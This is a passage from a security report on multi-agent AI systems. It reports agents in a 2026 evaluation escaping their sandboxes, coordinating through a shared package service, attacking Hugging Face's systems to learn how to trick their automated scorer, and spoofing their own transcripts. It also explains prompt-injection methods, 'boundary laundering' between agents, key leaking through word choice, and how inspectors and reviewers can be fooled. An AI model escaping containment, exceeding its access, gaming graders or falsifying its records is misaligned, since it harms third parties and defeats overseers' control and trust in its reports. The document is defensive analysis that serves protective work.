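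The other two bodies differ on how well existing standards can handle agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out a project in which the US standards agency NIST would apply existing standards, including OAuth, to agents. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June brief from an industry body for AI developers, lists identity management as an open problem and argues that OAuth and similar frameworks assume predictable software and a single authenticated party. But NIST is less confident than its plan suggests, and asks in the draft how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to handle delegation.

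NIST has no finished guidance yet. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 responses to the draft, but the programme for a conference talk on 10 November still described the project as being planned. Its first phase would cover agents inside companies and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. A2A is designed to connect agents from different organisations, so the guidance may be least complete for the agents that companies know least about.

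None of these documents measures how many attacks its recommendations would stop. OWASP's announcement claims that spoofed messages between agents have misdirected entire clusters, but it names no case, though it names one for memory poisoning. AGNTCY cites an OpenAI security evaluation, in which agents escaped their sandbox and reached Hugging Face's production systems, as a reason to tie permissions to a task. The agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw, which narrower permissions would not have closed. Such permissions might have limited what the agents could do afterwards, but the evaluation didn't test that.

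### Trust scores

Some systems could also take an agent's past behaviour into account. A simple trust score is

score = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

where g is the number of good results so far and b the number of bad ones. A new agent starts at 0.5. After 998 good results and no bad ones, its score is 0.999.

Suppose the coordinator accepts results only from agents with a score of at least 0.9, and an attacker takes over the agent with 998 good results. It would take 111 bad results, all of them detected, to bring the score below 0.9. Counting only the last 20 results would reduce this to two, but an attacker could then restore the score by behaving well for 20 tasks. An attacker could also start under a new name and reach 0.9 after eight good results. Under any of these rules, the agent still has a good score when it delivers its first harmful result, and one may be enough if it gets a malicious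 package installed.

Prompt injection makes the score even less informative, because the agent itself may not have changed. If a subagent handles 999 ordinary web pages well and follows a planted instruction on the thousandth, its high score still accurately reflects its average performance. But the coordinator needs to know whether the subagent followed a planted instruction on the page it just read.

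Scores are more useful for finding an agent that is consistently unreliable. In a similar experiment by Anthropic with four scouts, the agents received no scores and had to judge the scouts' reliability themselves. Even when the unreliable scout lied most often, Mythos 5 chose some wrong routes, and the Sonnet models chose more. If a scout had lied only once, after a long honest record, the agents would have had no earlier lies to learn from. A coordinator could reasonably use a score to choose between unfamiliar agents or to decide whose work to check first, but a high score shouldn't give an agent extra permissions.

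### When an authenticated agent relays an attack

The main objection to relying on identity is that an authenticated agent can still pass on an injected instruction, as the coding assistant's subagent does when it recommends the attacker's package. Better authentication wouldn't prevent this, and an operator who trusted messages more because they were signed might be worse off.

Permissions limit the damage even after an attack has fooled every model in the chain. If the coordinator's token doesn't allow it to install packages, the build server rejects the request, however convincing the summary was. The Frontier Model Forum recommends limits of this kind, outside the agent's reasoning, because nothing in a model's context can override them. The server must identify the sender of each request to apply the right permissions. Identification also helps the company work out afterwards which agent's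 token to cancel and which work to review.

An attacker can still do harm with permissions the task needs, such as editing code. Human approval can catch some of these cases if the approver has the right information. AGNTCY proposes showing the approver both the original task and the exact action, since neither is enough to judge by alone. Showing where the suggestion came from would also help. Someone who reads "install this package to fix the bug" may well agree, but might hesitate on learning that the idea came from a web page. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some users click through approval requests without reading them, so operators should limit these requests to actions that are hard to undo.

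## How far does isolation limit the damage?

Isolation determines what an agent can reach at all, so it still helps when an agent does harm with requests that its permissions allow. But agents must share data to work together, so every isolated system has openings for that data, and an attack can pass through them too.

### Three levels of isolation

Operators can separate the places where agents run their code, the data that agents hold, or the ways in which data may influence actions.

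| Level | What it blocks | What must still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate execution | One agent's code reading or changing another agent's files and programs | Software packages, results and permitted network traffic |
| Separate data and memory | One agent loading another's notes, documents or passwords | The task and the data it requires |
| Rules on data flow | Untrusted text deciding which action comes next | The content itself, such as text to summarise or send |

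A sandbox is an environment that confines an agent's code. A container is a lightweight sandbox whose programs share the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system, so code inside it must get past another barrier to reach the host.

In the coding example, a sandbox would confine the malicious package to the machine that builds the software. The sandbox wouldn't stop an agent that is allowed to send email from emailing customer records. A rule on data flow could prevent that, but it wouldn't protect against a flaw in the sandbox.

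### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated escaped from an evaluation at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. According to its August technical report, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws and had switched off some safeguards to do so. Each agent ran in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but all the sandboxes could reach one internal package service so that the agents could install software.

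The agents used that service as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

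No outsider had hijacked these agents. Many of them had tasks that were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Laurmaa quotes one of their messages: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

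The package service is the kind of shared resource that a designer can easily overlook, because its purpose was to deliver software and not to carry messages. METR points out that it wasn't built to keep its users' activity apart, and that the permissions an agent needed to install packages were enough to leave a message. One such service connects every pair of agents that can reach it. For n agents, the number of pairs is

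n(n − 1) / 2

or 719,400 for 1,200 agents. To find channels like this, an operator has to list everything that one agent can change, even indirectly, and another can observe. That includes caches, logs, file names and error messages as well as shared folders.

OpenAI had several warnings. Agents left notes in the package service in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. In June, responders to a security alert found agents using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, removed the login that agents shared and blocked the routes they had used. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages. OpenAI had closed particular routes but left the agents with a shared service, which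 it removed from these sandboxes altogether after the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, with hindsight.

The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated were spoofed in places, so that an agent appeared to run one command while running another. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may concern different records, but they give operators a reason to collect logs outside the sandbox, where an agent can't alter them.

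METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The counts are therefore good estimates but not exact.

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and a separate set around the whole cluster. If two barriers each fail once in a hundred attempts, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same attempt once in ten thousand. But if both let traffic through to the same vulnerable service, one flaw in that service can defeat them both. OpenAI is therefore also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can reach.

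### IsolateGPT and the user's approval

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, separate both the execution and the memory of applications that work for the same user. The applications come from different developers, who may be dishonest, and they may process hostile content. A central component called the hub connects them:

1. The user sends a request to the hub. A planning model there selects an application and predicts which others it may need.
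2. The hub starts the application in a separate process with its own language model and memory. It passes on the request and, with the user's permission, the data that the application needs.
3. If the application needs help from another, it asks the hub for a function, such as searching files. It can't contact the other application directly.
4. Ordinary software checks that the request has the required format and drops it if not. The hub also compares the request with its original plan.
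5. The user sees the request and approves or rejects it, with a warning if the hub did not expect it. The reply goes back through the hub and also needs approval.

Users can approve some kinds of exchange in advance. The components that pass messages contain no language model, so a planted instruction can't make them send a message somewhere else.

Suppose the coding assistant's subagent were one of these applications and read the malicious web page. If the subagent followed an instruction on the page to fetch private files, its request would not match the hub's plan, and the user would get a warning. But the coordinator expects a reply about the bug, so a reply recommending the attacker's package could have the right format and match the plan. The user would then have to recognise the problem. Wu and colleagues rely on users here because they know of no foolproof way to detect malicious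 instructions in ordinary language.

In a test of 1,598 attacks with GPT-4, 20.2 per cent succeeded against a comparison system without isolation. With isolation, 7.6 per cent reached a permission dialog, which always contained a warning. Those attacks could all succeed only if users approved every request, so 7.6 per cent is the upper limit in this test. If users approved a quarter of the requests despite the warning, 1.9 per cent of the attacks would succeed.

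Isolation also prevented accidental leaks. In one demonstration, a user gave medical details to an application that books doctor's appointments, then asked another application to book a flight. Without isolation, the system passed the medical details to the flight application. With isolation, the user could refuse to share them, but then had to enter the missing details for the flight by hand.

Wu and colleagues don't try to protect an application from hostile content it reads itself. An email application fooled by such content could still misuse the email account, but the damage is limited to what that one application can do.

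### CaMeL and the untrusted web page

Information-flow control techniques track where data came from and restrict what it can affect. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applies them to agents. It divides the work between a planning model, which never reads untrusted content, and a quarantined model, which reads it but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor that adds formal checks of an agent's behaviour, traces this division to a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. CaMeL extends that pattern by labelling each piece of data with its source.

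In the coding example, CaMeL would handle the web page as follows:

1. The planning model receives the user's request to fix the bug and a description of the available tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the page, extracts the description of the fault, produces a patch and runs the tests.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the page and stores the text in a variable labelled as coming from the web. The planning model doesn't receive this text.
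3. The program asks the quarantined model to extract the description of the fault. The page's planted instruction may fool this model, but the worst it can do is return a misleading answer.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with the same label. Anything the program computes from it also inherits the label.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's policies.

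The attacker's package isn't installed, because the program contains no step that installs packages and the page can't add one. If the plan did include such a step, the page might still supply the package's name. A policy has to cover that case. In simplified form, the sources of a computed value y are those of all the values that went into it:

sources(y) = sources(x₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(xₙ)

A policy could allow installation only if the package's name came from the user or an approved list. If the quarantined model took the name from the page, the name's sources would include the web, so the interpreter would block the installation.

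These rules don't make the content correct. The page could mislead the quarantined model into writing a patch with a security hole, and a policy that let the assistant save any patch would let this one through. A policy that blocked every patch influenced by the web would also block the fix the user asked for, so a person would have to review the patch.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL with and without policies. Without policies, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when the agent ran on the model MiMo-v2.5. Adding policies stopped every attack, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. In the tests without policies, one attack bypassed the separation. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the trusted planning model wrote a program that carried out whichever action the file named, which gave control to whoever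 had written the file.

Some requests have no clean solution. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill described in a document that an attacker wrote, paying the attacker is what the user literally requested. Garby and colleagues found that four independently developed systems failed on mostly the same small group of cases. They attribute this to a limit of information-flow control rather than a mistake in any one design.

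### When CaMeL agents delegate to one another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the coordinator to send Julie a summary of job applicants over Slack. A second agent read the applicants' records from a database, and the third could send Slack messages and emails. The database also contained a planted instruction to email the records to an outsider.

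The coordinator's planning model didn't read the records. But its program put the summary into a sentence asking the messaging agent to send it, and that agent treated the whole sentence as a request from its user. The messaging agent's planning model therefore read the planted instruction and added an email to the outsider. Each agent had followed its own plan exactly. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because the text changes from untrusted data to a trusted request when it moves between agents.

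They also prove that the problem is general. If agents delegate in a hierarchy and can pass on what their tools return, and at least one tool returns untrusted data, then some request will expose the system. This is because a user can always ask one agent to read the data and then use the result in an instruction to another.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each delegated task into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a set of labelled variables, which that model can use in its program without reading them. The coordinator would write "Send the provided content to the recipient" and pass the summary as a variable. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

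Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the designs on MultiAgentDojo, which they made by dividing the tools of an existing benchmark among groups of agents. They made 949 attack attempts for each model and design, without additional policies:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
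| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all the attacks, and every attack that still succeeded used boundary laundering. Where none of 949 attempts succeeded, the true success rate for those attacks could still be as high as 0.4 per cent, and attackers who adapted to the design might succeed more often. These low rates seem to conflict with the 138 successes that Garby and colleagues reported without policies. The attacks probably differed, since CaMeL without policies prevents new actions but doesn't stop a page from supplying harmful data to a planned action.

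Multi-CaMeL inherits a weakness in CaMeL's labels. For example, a program might set a variable to "no" and change it to "yes" only if a web page contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the variable keeps its trusted label, even though its value depends on the page. The design also covers only agents arranged in a tree. It doesn't yet extend to agents that communicate as equals or through shared memory, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

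A simpler rule can also fail if operators apply it only to individual agents. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, and discusses a proposal that no agent should have all three. In the job-applicant example, the database agent could not communicate externally and the messaging agent could not access the database. Together they had all three, so operators need to apply the rule to every group of agents that can exchange data.

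### An agent that inspects outgoing messages

The Next Web's *Why the next AI safety problem is the conversation between models* describes a stricter arrangement by Bar Mazuz, a former researcher in an Israeli intelligence unit. Each agent runs in a small virtual machine that it can't modify. It can communicate only through one narrow channel, where another agent inspects outgoing messages for instructions, hidden content and anything else that should not leave. The article relies on Mazuz's own account and gives no test results.

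The inspector has to read the messages, so it may be open to injection itself. In the coding example, instructions in the web page could make the subagent include a sentence in its summary that persuades the inspector to approve it. If the inspector can only accept or reject messages, fooling it is no worse than having no inspector. If it can also rewrite messages or use tools, it becomes a more attractive target than the agents it protects, because everything they send passes through it.

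An inspector should therefore have no tools, start afresh with each message and answer only yes or no. Starting afresh would also protect it from the gradual influence that Laurmaa measured among teammates, though nobody seems to have tested this on an inspector. But it would also make the inspector miss a secret split across several messages. Ordinary software could enforce size limits and permitted destinations before the inspector reads a message.

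The form of the messages matters as much as the number of routes. A channel is narrow in a useful sense only if it allows few different messages. A status report with four possible values carries at most

log₂ 4 = 2 bits

A subagent that can report only one of four status values would need 128 reports to leak a 256-bit key, and software could limit how often it sends them. If it can write a free-text summary, it could hide the whole key in its choice of words, even though the summary passes through a single channel. But a subagent can't explain a bug with four status values, so a useful channel has to carry more information, which makes the inspector's judgement more important.

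OpenAI has some evidence on a related safeguard, in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions. In preliminary tests on records of the Hugging Face incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This is encouraging, but the reviewer was not in place when the agents acted, and agents or attackers who knew about it could try to mislead it.

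### Separate rights over caches and weights

Sandboxing agents doesn't separate their caches or weights if they all use the same model server. Giving each customer a separate KV cache would stop corrupted entries and timing leaks from crossing between customers. Within one customer's cache, entries computed from web pages need their own label because later tasks may reuse them.

CaMeL's separation would also have to apply to latent handoffs. The planning model is protected from a web page only because it never processes the page. If it read a cache of the page, the page would influence the plan directly, even if the software had labelled the cache correctly. The quarantined model could read the cache instead and return labelled text, but this would lose some of the speed that makes handoffs attractive.

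For weights, an operator can separate the rights to read them, edit them and release a new version:

| Component | Read | Edit | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software that serves the model | Yes | No | No |
| Tool that audits the model | Yes | No | No |
| Agent that trains or edits models | A copy | A copy | No |
| Release system, after human approval | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training agent can write only to a copy of the weights, an attacker who hijacks it can damage only that copy. If the release system can publish files but not edit them, an attacker who compromises it could still publish the wrong file. Making a checkpoint read-only prevents changes to the stored file, but not to the weights the server has already loaded into memory. Read access also needs limits, because someone who copies the weights can use them to prepare an attack elsewhere.

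After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. These steps limited further use of the models, but because they came after the attack, they don't show how well such restrictions would prevent one. Researchers seem not to have tested separate caches, read-only checkpoints or separate release rights against the attacks on caches and weights described earlier.

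### The cost in speed, usefulness and cooperation

The best evidence on costs comes from the application-level designs:

| Measure | Cost in tests |
| --- | --- |
| IsolateGPT | Under 30% extra time for about three quarters of queries, with the same share of tasks completed |
| CaMeL in each agent | Task success 21.6 percentage points lower on average |
| Multi-CaMeL | A further 3.2 points lower |
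| Agent inspecting a narrow channel | No published measurement |

The CaMeL figures come from Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests of five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. The two strongest models lost only 13.4 points with CaMeL and a further 0.85 with multi-CaMeL, so the loss may shrink as models improve. Garby and colleagues report that a newer design, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security without reducing task success, but other researchers have not yet confirmed this.

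Most of the loss occurs because the planning model has to write its program before it knows what the tools will return. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do this only if its program allowed for it. In some tests, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested period returned data for a nearby one, and the program continued as if it had the right data. Debugging is hard for this approach because each discovery can change what the agent needs to do next.

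The benefit of isolation also varies by model. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on MultiAgentDojo without CaMeL, so CaMeL's measured drawbacks came with no measured security benefit. This doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is safe in general, since Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model tested.

For the coding assistant, a reasonable compromise would be to let agents investigate freely in a disposable virtual machine that contains no passwords or customer data and has its own copy of the package service. A malicious package installed there could do little harm. The patch would leave the machine as plain text, without caches or installed software, and a person would review it before it reached the main code. The team would lose some speed, and agents working on related bugs could no longer share discoveries as they made them.
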